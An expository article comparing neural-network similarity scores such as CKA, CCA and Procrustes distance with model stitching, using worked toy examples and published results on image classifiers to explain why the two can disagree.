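# When model stitching and representational similarity scores disagree

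## What stitching and similarity scores measure

Similarity scores and model stitching both test whether two neural networks represent their inputs alike. A similarity score is a number computed only from the networks' activations, the values that a layer's units take when inputs pass through. Model stitching joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of the other and measures how well the combination does its task. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of layers. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) compared two image classifiers of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. One network learned from labelled photographs throughout. The other learned its features without labels, by a method called SimCLR, and used labels only for a simple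 classifier at the end. On centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score that runs from 0 to 1, the lowest-scoring pair of layers scored 0.35. Yet stitching the two networks together added at most 3 percentage points of error at any layer.

Similarity scores and stitching results can disagree and both be right, because they measure different things. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) calls these representational similarity and functional similarity. Representational similarity concerns the geometry and statistics of the activations, regardless of the rest of the network. Functional similarity concerns the parts of the network that produce and process those activations. The paper's test for it is whether network B can achieve its task using network A's representations.

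Definitions of "functional similarity" vary a little. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for comparisons of final outputs, which leaves no obvious place for stitching at an inner layer. Its account of how functional and representational similarity relate is useful under either definition. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. But two networks can reach the same outputs through quite different representations. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't expect the two kinds of measure to correlate in general.

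Stitching came first, in Lenc and Vedaldi's *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They built hybrids out of image-recognition networks and called them "Franken-CNNs". A network retrained on the same data can end up with different weights, and they wanted to know whether such differences were real or only apparent. If a hybrid performed as well as the originals, they counted the two representations as equivalent. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, adapted an established statistical technique, canonical correlation analysis, because they wanted a method fast enough to compare every layer with every other throughout training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that scores of this kind missed plain correspondences between networks, and proposed CKA,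 which they took from earlier work on kernel methods. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues and Csiszárik and colleagues independently returned to stitching and compared it with CKA.

### Scores that use activations alone

A researcher obtains a representation by running $n$ inputs through a network and recording the $p$ units of one layer in a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Running the same inputs in the same order through a second network gives $Y$, which also has $n$ rows but may have a different number of columns. Unit 7 of one network need not correspond to unit 7 of the other, so subtracting one matrix from the other would be meaningless even if their sizes matched. Each score handles this mismatch differently. The formulas all assume centred columns, meaning each unit's average over the inputs is zero.

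Convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, output a grid of positions with several channels at each position. This grid has to be flattened into a matrix before a similarity score can be computed, and Raghu and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The first treats each position as an additional row, so the columns are the channels. This suits comparisons of the same layer in two networks, where the positions correspond. The second makes a separate column for each channel at each position, which also works for layers whose positions don't correspond. The two methods produce different matrices, so a score for a convolutional layer means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

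Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator looks like a comparison of units: each entry of $X^\top Y$ is, up to a constant, the covariance of one unit in the first network with one unit in the second. Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same quantity is also a comparison of inputs. The matrix $XX^\top$ has a row and a column for every input, and each entry is the dot product of the activations for two inputs, so it records how alike the first network makes those two inputs. $YY^\top$ does the same for the second network. Write each of these matrices out as one long list of numbers, and linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It therefore compares the pattern of similarities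 among inputs. If the photographs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other, and those far apart are far apart in both, CKA is near 1. It is 0 when no unit in one network has any linear correlation with any unit in the other. Kornblith and colleagues also defined a version with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel in place of the dot product, but it gave similar results in most of their experiments, and the linear version has become the usual one.

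For example, suppose a layer of network A has two units, and four photographs produce the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). A layer of network B has one unit, with the values 1, −1, 0 and 0 on the same photographs, so B has A's first unit but not its second. Then $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$ is 4, $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F$ is $\sqrt 8$ and $\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F$ is 2, so CKA is $4/(2\sqrt 8)$, or about 0.71.

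Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) starts from the columns. It looks for a weighted sum of the units in $X$ and a weighted sum of the units in $Y$ that correlate with each other as strongly as possible over the inputs. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that each new weighted sum is orthogonal to the earlier ones from the same network:

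$$\rho_i=\max_{a_i,\,b_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xa_i,\;Yb_i)$$

The search stops after $p_1$ pairs of directions, where $p_1$ is the number of columns in the narrower representation. Papers usually report the mean correlation, $\bar\rho=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i$, though some average the squares. In the toy case the mean is exactly 1, because B's only unit correlates perfectly with A's first unit and the mean, taken over the smaller width, doesn't include A's second unit.

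So CKA gives 0.71 and CCA gives 1 for the same twelve numbers. Part of the gap comes from dividing by the smaller width, but there is a deeper difference, which Kornblith and colleagues bring out by rewriting both scores in terms of principal components. Let $u_i$ and $v_j$ be the principal components of $X$ and $Y$, scaled to length 1, and let $\lambda_i$ and $\mu_j$ be proportional to the variance that each one carries. Then

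$$\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_i\rho_i^2=\frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

CCA and CKA both add up the squared overlaps between components. CCA weights every overlap equally, while CKA weights each one by variance, so a few large components can almost entirely determine a CKA value.

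Equal weighting is a problem if most of the small components are noise, as Raghu and colleagues believed they were in trained networks. Their method, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), keeps only the largest principal components of each representation, enough to explain 99% of the variance, then runs CCA on these and reports the mean correlation. They had some evidence that a few directions are enough. When they projected a 512-unit layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 onto the top 25 directions that SVCCA had found, without any retraining, accuracy stayed nearly the same.

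Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which Morcos, Raghu and Bengio proposed in 2018, keeps all the directions and replaces the plain mean with a weighted one:

$$\mathrm{PWCCA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i=\sum_j\lvert\langle Xa_i,\,x_j\rangle\rvert$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A canonical direction gets a large weight if it accounts for much of the original activations. The weights come from $X$ only, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

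Procrustes distance is the most literal of these measures. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports the distance left over:

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F=\left(\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*\right)^{1/2}$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If the widths differ, one can pad the narrower matrix with columns of zeros. In the toy case the distance is $\sqrt 2$, the length of the column that B lacks. Unlike the other scores, Procrustes distance falls as similarity rises. It is zero for a perfect match and has no fixed upper limit. Some papers report the squared distance, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

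Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity scores. They trained ten convolutional networks of identical design from different random starting weights, took each layer of one network, and looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer in the same position. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 1.4% with mean CCA. With SVCCA, it was correct 9.9% of the time using the mean correlation and 15.1% using the mean square. The large gap on these networks did a lot for CKA's reputation. On Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, all the scores did better than chance and the differences were small. But the check only establishes that a score can match layers by position. Testing whether one network could actually use the other's layer requires the rest of the network.

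### Joining two networks

Stitching needs two trained networks, and the weights of both stay fixed. The source, $f$, supplies its layers up to layer $i$. The receiver, $g$, supplies its layers after layer $j$. Between them goes the stitcher, $T$, which turns the source's activations into input for the receiver's upper layers. The stitched network is the composition

$$g_{>j}\circ T\circ f_{\le i}$$

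and $T$ is the only part that anyone fits.

A stitcher is necessary because the units of two networks come in no common order. Even an exact copy of the receiver with its units shuffled would fail as a source if plugged in directly. But the stitcher has to be simple. Lenc and Vedaldi noted that if the input can be recovered from a representation, some map from that representation to any other always exists, so the interesting question is whether a simple map is enough. A powerful stitcher could also end up solving the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about retraining the receiver's upper layers, which allows so much freedom that, in their experiments, the method could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

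The stitcher is usually an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant. In convolutional networks it is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position of the grid, so it can mix channels but can't move information from one part of the image to another. In a Transformer, the same map applies to every token (a word fragment or image patch). When two grids differ in size, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) first resizes one of them by interpolation.

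The result can be reported as a stitching penalty or as a relative accuracy. The stitching penalty, which Bansal and colleagues use, is the error of the stitched network minus the error of the intact receiver. Relative accuracy, which Csiszárik and colleagues prefer, is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the intact receiver. If a receiver makes 8% errors by itself and 11% when stitched, the penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 89/92, or about 0.97. A penalty of zero or less means that the receiver performs at least as well with the source's layers as with its own. Bansal and colleagues reasonably consider units of error an advantage, because anyone who knows the task can interpret 3 points of error, while the difference between a CKA of 0.9 and one of 0.8 is hard to interpret. However, stitching requires a training run for each pair of layers, and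 the result holds only for the task in question.

The stitching penalty also depends on which network is the source. In the toy case, with A as source and B as receiver, the stitcher can drop A's second unit and give B's upper layers exactly the input they had before, so the penalty is zero. With B as source and A as receiver, photographs 3 and 4 both reach the stitcher as 0, and no stitcher can distinguish them. If the task requires telling them apart, the stitched network must fail on at least one. CKA is 0.71 in either direction.

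A linear probe is a related, simpler test that uses a linear classifier, trained on a frozen representation, to find out what can be read from it. Probes do badly on early layers, even good ones, because the classes are not yet linearly separable there. Stitching avoids this problem because the receiver's upper layers perform the remaining nonlinear computation.

### Two ways to fit the stitcher

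Csiszárik and colleagues distinguish two methods, and the choice between them turns out to matter a good deal. Task-loss matching trains the stitcher on the task itself. For inputs $x$ with labels $y$ and a loss function $\mathcal L$ that measures error, the objective is

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\;y\big)$$

The training signal passes back through the receiver's fixed upper layers to reach $T$. Bansal and colleagues fit their stitchers this way. Csiszárik and colleagues do too, but they mostly replace the labels with the intact receiver's own outputs, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver. They tried both targets and found that the results correlated very highly. Ordinary gradient training like this can settle on a poor solution, so a high penalty may mean that no good stitcher exists or that training didn't find one. Csiszárik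 and colleagues got the most stable results when they started from the direct matching solution.

Direct matching ignores the task. It looks for the stitcher whose output lies closest to the activations that the receiver would have produced for itself:

$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \big\lVert T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert_F$$

Direct matching needs no labels and no gradient training. With an affine stitcher, it is a least-squares problem. For centred matrices of source activations $X$ and target activations $Y$, the solution is $M=X^{+}Y$, where $X^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $X$. Balogh and Jelasity compute it from 100 sampled images.

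Direct matching is both a similarity measure and a stitching method, as Balogh and Jelasity point out. The error left after fitting the map is a distance between the two representations, and one can compute it without running the receiver's upper layers. The fitted map is also a stitcher, so one can insert it between the two half-networks and measure accuracy. If the map is restricted to rotations and reflections, the best one is the $Q$ in the Procrustes formula, and it is also a stitcher. Csiszárik and colleagues found that on later layers it reached the same accuracy as unrestricted least squares.

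Least-squares matching gives the most weight to the directions in which the receiver's activations vary most, whether or not the upper layers use them. Task-loss matching can get those directions wrong as long as the final answer is right. Csiszárik and colleagues start task-loss training from the least-squares solution. Because that solution already minimizes the distance to the receiver's activations, any change training makes to the stitched activations to gain accuracy can only increase that distance.

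## What each measure ignores, with worked examples

A useful similarity measure has to ignore some differences, such as the order of a layer's units. A measure is invariant to a change if the change doesn't alter its result. CCA, CKA and stitching are invariant to different changes, which is enough to make them disagree.

The table shows how altering only one of two representations affects each measure. The stitching column assumes the best possible affine stitcher, with the altered network as the source.

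| Change to one representation | Mean CCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Stitching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering, rotating or reflecting the units | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Scaling all units by the same factor | no effect | no effect | changes | no effect |
| Scaling units by different factors | no effect | changes | changes | no effect |
| Any other invertible linear map | no effect | changes | changes | no effect |
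| Adding units of pure noise | no effect if the other representation is no wider | changes | changes | no effect |

### Where the invariances come from

CCA searches over all weighted sums of a layer's units. Multiplying $X$ by an invertible matrix $A$ leaves the same set of weighted sums available, so the search finds the same correlations. Raghu and colleagues considered this an advantage. Suppose the next layer computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$. If $X$ becomes $XA$ and the weights $W$ become $A^{-1}W$, the output stays the same, and the network seems to operate as it did before.

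Kornblith and colleagues disagreed, because the scale of each direction carries information. Networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large principal components, and gradient training depends on scale. They also found differences in scale between the attention and feed-forward parts of Transformers that CCA can't detect. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds the example of batch normalization, a common operation that rescales units separately. This is an invertible linear change, but it alters the network's behaviour, so it's unclear that a similarity score should ignore it. Raghu and colleagues' argument assumes that the next layer compensates for $A$, and we can't check that from activations alone.

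CKA depends on $X$ only through the matrix of dot products $XX^\top$. A rotation $Q$ leaves CKA unchanged because $(XQ)(XQ)^\top=XQQ^\top X^\top=XX^\top$. A uniform scale factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, but different factors for different units don't cancel. For example, if two independent features have variance 1 and the first is multiplied by 10, CKA between the original and altered versions is $101/(\sqrt2\,\sqrt{10001})$, or about 0.71. CCA is still 1, and a linear stitcher can undo the change by dividing the first feature by 10.

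A score that ignores both rotations and separate rescaling of each axis must also ignore every invertible linear transformation, as CCA does. This is because, as Kornblith and colleagues point out, every invertible matrix is a rotation, followed by a separate rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation (each possibly with a reflection).

Among the CCA variants, SVCCA ignores an invertible map only if its truncation step keeps the same subspace after the map is applied. PWCCA takes its weights from the individual units of $X$, so even rotating $X$ can change the result. Procrustes distance ignores rotations but not overall scale, so *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) first divides each representation by its Frobenius norm.

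Stitching's invariances come from both the stitcher and the receiver. The stitcher can undo any change whose inverse it can express. Bansal and colleagues note that this makes the invariance a choice. An affine stitcher makes the penalty invariant to every invertible linear map of the source, while a stitcher restricted to rotations makes it invariant only to rotations. The receiver adds a second kind of invariance. If changes along some direction don't affect the output of its upper layers, errors in that direction don't increase the penalty. A similarity score can't have this second kind of invariance because its formula doesn't include the upper layers.

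For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't mean that a network can use the activations as they are. Csiszárik and colleagues observe that arbitrarily rotating a layer's activations leaves their CKA with the originals at 1, but the network's upper layers are sensitive to rotation and usually fail on the rotated activations. They therefore ruled out CKA as an objective for fitting stitchers. CCA would be even less suitable, because an invertible linear stitcher doesn't change the CCA score.

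### Example 1: a thousand noise features

Let representation $X$ consist of ten independent features, each with variance 1. Let $Y$ consist of the same ten features plus 1,000 noise features, also independent and with variance 1. Bansal and colleagues use a similar case to argue that CKA penalizes unimportant differences. Assume there are far more inputs than features, so that sample covariances are close to their true values, and divide everything by the number of inputs.

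The matrix $X^\top Y$ then has ten entries equal to 1, one for each shared feature, and zeros elsewhere, so its squared Frobenius norm is 10. $X^\top X$ is the 10×10 identity matrix, with norm $\sqrt{10}$, and $Y^\top Y$ is the 1,010×1,010 identity matrix, with norm $\sqrt{1010}$. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{10}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{1010}}=\sqrt{\frac{10}{1010}}\approx 0.10$$

$Y$ contains all ten features of $X$ intact, so all ten CCA correlations are 1, and so is their mean. When $Y$ is the source and $X$'s network is the receiver, the stitcher copies the ten real features and gives the other 1,000 a weight of zero. The receiver gets its original input, so the penalty is zero.

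For the same total noise variance, CKA falls further when the noise is concentrated in fewer features, because the formula squares the variances. If the variance of each of the 1,000 noise features is reduced to 0.01, their total variance is 10, the same as that of the ten real features. Half of the variance in $Y$ is then noise, but CKA is $\sqrt{10/10.1}$, or 0.995. If a single noise feature has all of that noise variance instead, CKA is $\sqrt{10/110}$, or 0.30. The stitcher can remove the noise in both cases.

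The assumption about the number of inputs matters a lot for CCA. With only 1,000 inputs, combinations of the 1,010 columns of $Y$ could reproduce any centred column of 1,000 numbers, so CCA would report a perfect match between $Y$ and any representation. Kornblith and colleagues prove that, in general, once a representation is at least as wide as the number of inputs, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish it from any other representation of full rank. Real layers can be this wide. A grid of 32×32 positions with 64 channels, flattened to one column per channel and position, has 65,536 columns, more than the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) found more generally, in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, that the more freedom a measure has to align two representations, the more inputs it needs before its value settles.

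### Example 2: a small feature that decides the label

Representation A has two independent coordinates, both symmetric around zero, with variances 100 and 1. The label is the sign of the second coordinate, and A's upper layers predict the label perfectly. Representation B has only the first coordinate.

The only nonzero covariance between A and B is the 100 that they share, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1^2}\;\cdot\;100}\approx 0.99995$$

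If we now stitch B into A's upper layers, the stitcher receives only the first coordinate. That coordinate is independent of the label, and so is anything computed from it. The stitched network is therefore right half the time, which is chance, no matter how powerful the stitcher is.

Like CKA, direct matching gives a misleadingly high score. The least-squares map from B to A copies the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. It reproduces 100/101 of A's variance, just over 99%, but the task uses only the second coordinate, which is the missing 1%.

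Mean CCA also gives a misleading score of 1, but only because it averages over the dimensions of the narrower representation, which has a single column. If B gets a second column of independent noise with variance 1, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so mean CCA falls to 0.5, while CKA is still 0.9999 and stitching still gives chance accuracy. Mean CCA weights all canonical correlations equally, which makes it sensitive to small features whether or not they are useful.

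Ding and colleagues found that CKA was similarly insensitive to the loss of small components in BERT, a language model, so the problem is not limited to constructed examples like the one with variances of 100 and 1.

### Example 3: a shuffled grid

In the third case, we flatten a convolutional layer's activations so that every channel at every position has its own column, then shuffle the positions in the same way for every image. This only reorders the columns, which is a special case of rotation and reflection, so CKA between the original and shuffled versions is exactly 1. Mean CCA is also 1, and the Procrustes distance is 0.

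A 1×1 convolution can't undo the shuffle, because it can't move anything between positions. A very small network is enough to show the consequences. Its layer has one channel and four positions in a row, and four images produce these activations:

| Class | Original | Positions 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| Block | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| Stripes | 1 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
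| Stripes | 0 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

The upper layers add up the absolute differences between neighbouring positions. The total is 1 for a block and 3 for stripes, and the network outputs "stripes" if the total is above 2. It classifies all four images correctly.

With the swapped version as the source, blocks give 3 and stripes give 1, so every answer is wrong. With one channel, the stitcher can only multiply all the activations by a number $a$ and add a constant. The constant cancels in the differences, so the totals become $3|a|$ for blocks and $|a|$ for stripes. Getting both classes right would require $3|a| < 2$ and $|a| > 2$, which is impossible. At best, the stitched network gives the same answer for all four images and is right on two of them.

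Bansal and colleagues use the shuffling example to argue that CKA's invariance to every rotation is too broad for image networks. They are right, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a shuffle, because convolutions keep the contents of the grid roughly in place. When they stitched two networks that differed only in their random start, enlarging the stitcher's window from 1×1 to as much as 9×9 positions hardly changed the error, which suggests there was little spatial misalignment to repair. The example matters in practice because of how researchers compute the scores.

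### Flattened scores against channel-by-channel stitching

Published comparisons often compute CKA on activations flattened in this way and then stitch with a 1×1 convolution. Flattened CKA is unchanged by any rotation of the whole grid, including rotations that mix the top left corner of an image with the bottom right, whereas the 1×1 stitcher can only apply the same linear map to the channels at every position.

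For the four images above, the same activations give the highest or lowest possible CKA score, depending on how they are arranged. Flattening makes each version a matrix with four rows and four columns, and CKA between the two is 1. Treating each position as a separate row, as the stitcher does, makes each version a single column of sixteen numbers. The two columns agree in eight places and disagree in eight, so their correlation is zero and CKA is 0.

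Flattening doesn't always raise the CKA score, so one can't correct for its effect by assuming that it does. Centring a flattened matrix subtracts each channel's average at each position, which removes any spatial pattern common to all images, such as an effect at the borders. Centring the channel-wise matrix subtracts only each channel's overall average, so a common pattern survives. If both networks have that pattern, it can raise their channel-wise CKA.

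Williams and colleagues identified the problem in earlier work with CCA and CKA. On test images made from handwritten digits, measures that ignored the grid treated scrambled images as equivalent to intact ones. They proposed a distance that allows rotations of the channels but only shifts of the grid as a whole. The best shifts between trained networks were typically close to zero, so they recommended dropping the shifts and treating positions as rows. This version also takes less computation and needs fewer images. The flattened distance was still rising with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while the convolutional one approached its final value sooner. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) later used their distances without the restriction to channels.

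The mismatch probably affects one of the main comparisons between CKA and stitching. Bansal and colleagues write that shuffling positions inside a network doesn't affect CKA. That is true only of flattened activations, so they probably computed CKA on those, while their convolutional stitchers are 1×1. This doesn't show that flattening caused their low CKA values, but a channel-wise score might have been different. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, call it mathematically inconsistent to compare CKA on convolutional features with 1×1 stitchers, and they limit that part of their study to fully connected networks, which have no spatial grid.

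If two layers have grids of the same size, the simplest remedy is to compute CKA with positions as rows. Making the stitcher as flexible as flattened CKA is much less practical, because it would then have enough weights that it might learn the task by itself. For an 8×8 grid with 64 channels, a 1×1 stitcher has 64², or 4,096, weights, while a linear map between the flattened activations has nearly 17 million.

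### Direction and units

Even when stitching and similarity scores compare the same representations, the stitching result can depend on direction. In the earlier toy case, A's layer stitched into B without hurting performance, but stitching B's layer into A could fail. CKA, mean CCA and Procrustes distance are symmetric, so they can't show that one representation contains the other.

Almudévar and Ortega argue that one successful stitch is not enough to call two representations functionally similar. Their example is the input and output of a single layer. The layer maps its input to its output, but if it discards information, no map can recover the input from the output. They fitted stitchers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained networks. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often near zero, but for many pairs it was substantial.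 They propose reporting the lower of the two relative accuracies. This is a strict standard, but it doesn't show which network lacks information, so it seems better to report both numbers.

Similarity scores also aren't measured in units of task performance, and the same CKA value can accompany very different stitching results. In Example 1, CKA was 0.10 and stitching did not reduce performance. CKA is also 0.10 for two representations that each have ten unit-variance features, all independent, and share just one. The squared norm of $X^\top Y$ is 1, and the norms of $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are $\sqrt{10}$ each. Here a stitcher can recover only one of the receiver's ten features, so the stitched network will do badly if the task needs all ten.

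The stitching penalty depends on the task. Suppose the label in Example 2 had been the sign of the first coordinate, and A's upper layers had learned to use that instead. The activations would be the same and CKA would still be 0.99995, but stitching B into A would give 100% accuracy instead of chance.

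## Layers with low similarity scores that stitch well

Pairs of trained networks can also have a low CKA and still stitch together with little or no loss. The score may be low because the networks have large features that the receiver's upper layers don't need, because a few inputs with extreme activations dominate it, or because the researchers used too few inputs to estimate it properly. Researchers can address the last two problems by changing the sample, but unneeded features will lower the score on any sample.

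### Networks that differ in seed, training method or data

Most of the evidence dates from 2021, when Bansal and colleagues compared CKA with stitching for several kinds of network pairs. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10.

| Difference between the networks | CKA | Effect of stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | varies, can be 0 | adds up to 3 points of error |
| SimCLR or supervised training | 0.35 to 0.9 | adds up to 3 points of error |
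| 5,000 or 25,000 training images | can be 0 | better layers reduce the receiver's error |
| 80 or 160 passes through the data | high | better layers reduce the receiver's error |

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training images. To compare seeds, Bansal and colleagues trained two networks of each of six designs, including an 18-layer and a 164-layer ResNet (a convolutional network with shortcut connections around its blocks) and a Vision Transformer. At every layer they tried, the stitched network's error stayed close to that of the intact networks. The same was true of networks trained on separate sets of images. They conjecture that ordinary training almost always produces networks that can be stitched at any layer.

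The first row, the most extreme version of the seed result, seems to combine one group's stitching with a CKA of 0 from another group's networks. A footnote attributes the CKA value to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), by Thao Nguyen, Maithra Raghu and Simon Kornblith, which found large differences between seeds in very deep or very wide networks. When Bansal and colleagues computed CKA between two seeds of their 18-layer ResNet, the two were more alike than the SimCLR and supervised networks.

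The SimCLR comparison doesn't have this problem, because both measurements come from the same networks. Stitching worked in both directions, with about the same penalty as for a change of seed. Bansal and colleagues also stitched larger networks trained on ImageNet, where a supervised network could use layers from all three self-supervised methods. Their summary table gives up to 5 points of added error for self-supervision, with the higher figure presumably from ImageNet. They conclude that the SimCLR and supervised representations differ only superficially, in directions that don't matter for classification. That is plausible, but they didn't identify those directions or check that CKA rises without them. Flattening the convolutional grid may also explain some of the gap between the CKA and stitching results.

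In the comparison of training sets, the receiver was trained on 10,000 images. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images reduced its error. Layers from a network trained on 5,000 images did about as well as the receiver's own near the input, but much worse in the middle. The CKA values compare the 5,000-image and 25,000-image networks, which isn't quite the pair in the main experiment. The low score may still be accurate, since the network with more data has probably learned features that the other one lacks. CKA is symmetric, so it can't show that this difference is an improvement.

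A CKA of exactly 0 would be hard to reconcile with successful stitching. It requires $X^\top Y=0$, and then for any linear stitcher $M$

$$(XM)^\top Y=M^\top X^\top Y=0$$

If CKA were exactly zero, the stitched activations would have no linear correlation with the receiver's own activations at that layer, and it's hard to see how the upper layers could use them. So the reported zeros are presumably small positive values. Since CKA weights components by variance, the most likely explanation is that the largest components don't match while many smaller ones do.

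Bansal and colleagues argue from these results that stitching is a much better tool than CKA for studying representations. They say that its units are interpretable, that it can show which representation is better, and that it ignores features that are pure noise. They also argue that its results fit the intuition that successful networks learn similar things, which they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, after Tolstoy's line about happy families. This last argument is weak because the experiments were supposed to test whether successful networks learn similar things, so we can't use the expected answer to choose the measure. A method that rated every pair of networks as similar would fit the intuition just as well.

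Stitching does not always succeed. In a test where the source was an untrained network with random weights, the stitching penalty was low for early layers and high for later ones. But CKA followed the same trend, so this test gives no reason to prefer stitching over CKA.

### Small samples usually raise CKA

Estimation error is an unlikely explanation for low scores, because it usually raises standard CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* explains that CKA tends towards 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs, even for random, unrelated matrices.

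The size of the effect is easy to work out for noise. Let $X$ and $Y$ each contain $n$ inputs and $p$ features of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The expected value of $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2$ is $np^2$, while that of $\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F^2$ is about $np^2+n^2p$. So

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}$$

*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models, computes CKA on 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions and warns that values near 1 are weak evidence at that sample size. Two sets of pure noise with the same sample size and dimensions would have a CKA of 0.94. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have units, so this upward bias is smaller for them. A debiased version of CKA removes the bias and can take values from −1 to 1.

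Linear CKA seems to be stable on ordinary image networks when computed on a few thousand inputs. Csiszárik and colleagues got indistinguishable values using between 2,500 and 10,000 images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA had stabilized by 10,000 ImageNet images, although CKA with a narrow Gaussian kernel needed 30,000. Even a stable score can depend more on some inputs than on others.

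### A few images can dominate the score

The differences between seeds that Bansal and colleagues cite are part of what is called block structure. In very deep or wide networks, CKA is high among a long run of consecutive layers in the same network, but those layers can look very different in a network trained from another seed. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* showed that a single principal component explains much of the variance in these layers, and that removing it almost eliminates the block.

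Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the component to a small group of images. In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most test images had small values on the first principal component, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. The images with large values all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. To test whether the background was responsible, the researchers filled whole images with the colour of their top left pixel. Solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the originals, while solid white images had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

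This can explain a low CKA between seeds. As the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both networks, CKA approaches $\langle u_1,v_1\rangle^2$, the squared overlap between the two first components. Everything else in the layer stops counting. Suppose that in each network one component carries 90% of the variance and ten others carry 1% each. If the ten small components match perfectly but the large ones are unrelated, then

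$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10\times0.01^2}{0.9^2+10\times0.01^2}\approx0.001$$

A stitcher could still transfer all ten small components.

When Nguyen and colleagues left out the 10% of images with the most extreme values, the block structure disappeared in all three training runs. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough. They used an unbiased estimator on the full test set, so a small sample can't be the cause. They also trained networks with a penalty whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. The penalty eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy and made networks from different seeds more alike. A network evidently doesn't need the dominant component to do well, but one that has it may still use it.

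Bansal and colleagues also stitched 164-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, and those stitched well. Dominant images would probably have lowered CKA between their networks too. But the two groups trained their networks differently, Nguyen and colleagues didn't stitch theirs, and Bansal and colleagues give no CKA values at that depth. Stitching one such pair and computing its CKA with and without the dominant images would test the explanation. It also may not apply to the SimCLR result, since block structure appears in networks that are large relative to their training set, and smaller ones trained on CIFAR-10 don't have it.

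### Moving a few points on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how much a group of points can affect the score. Start with a centred representation $X$ and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs where they are and shift all the others by a distance $c$ in one direction. As $c$ grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

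$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{R}$$

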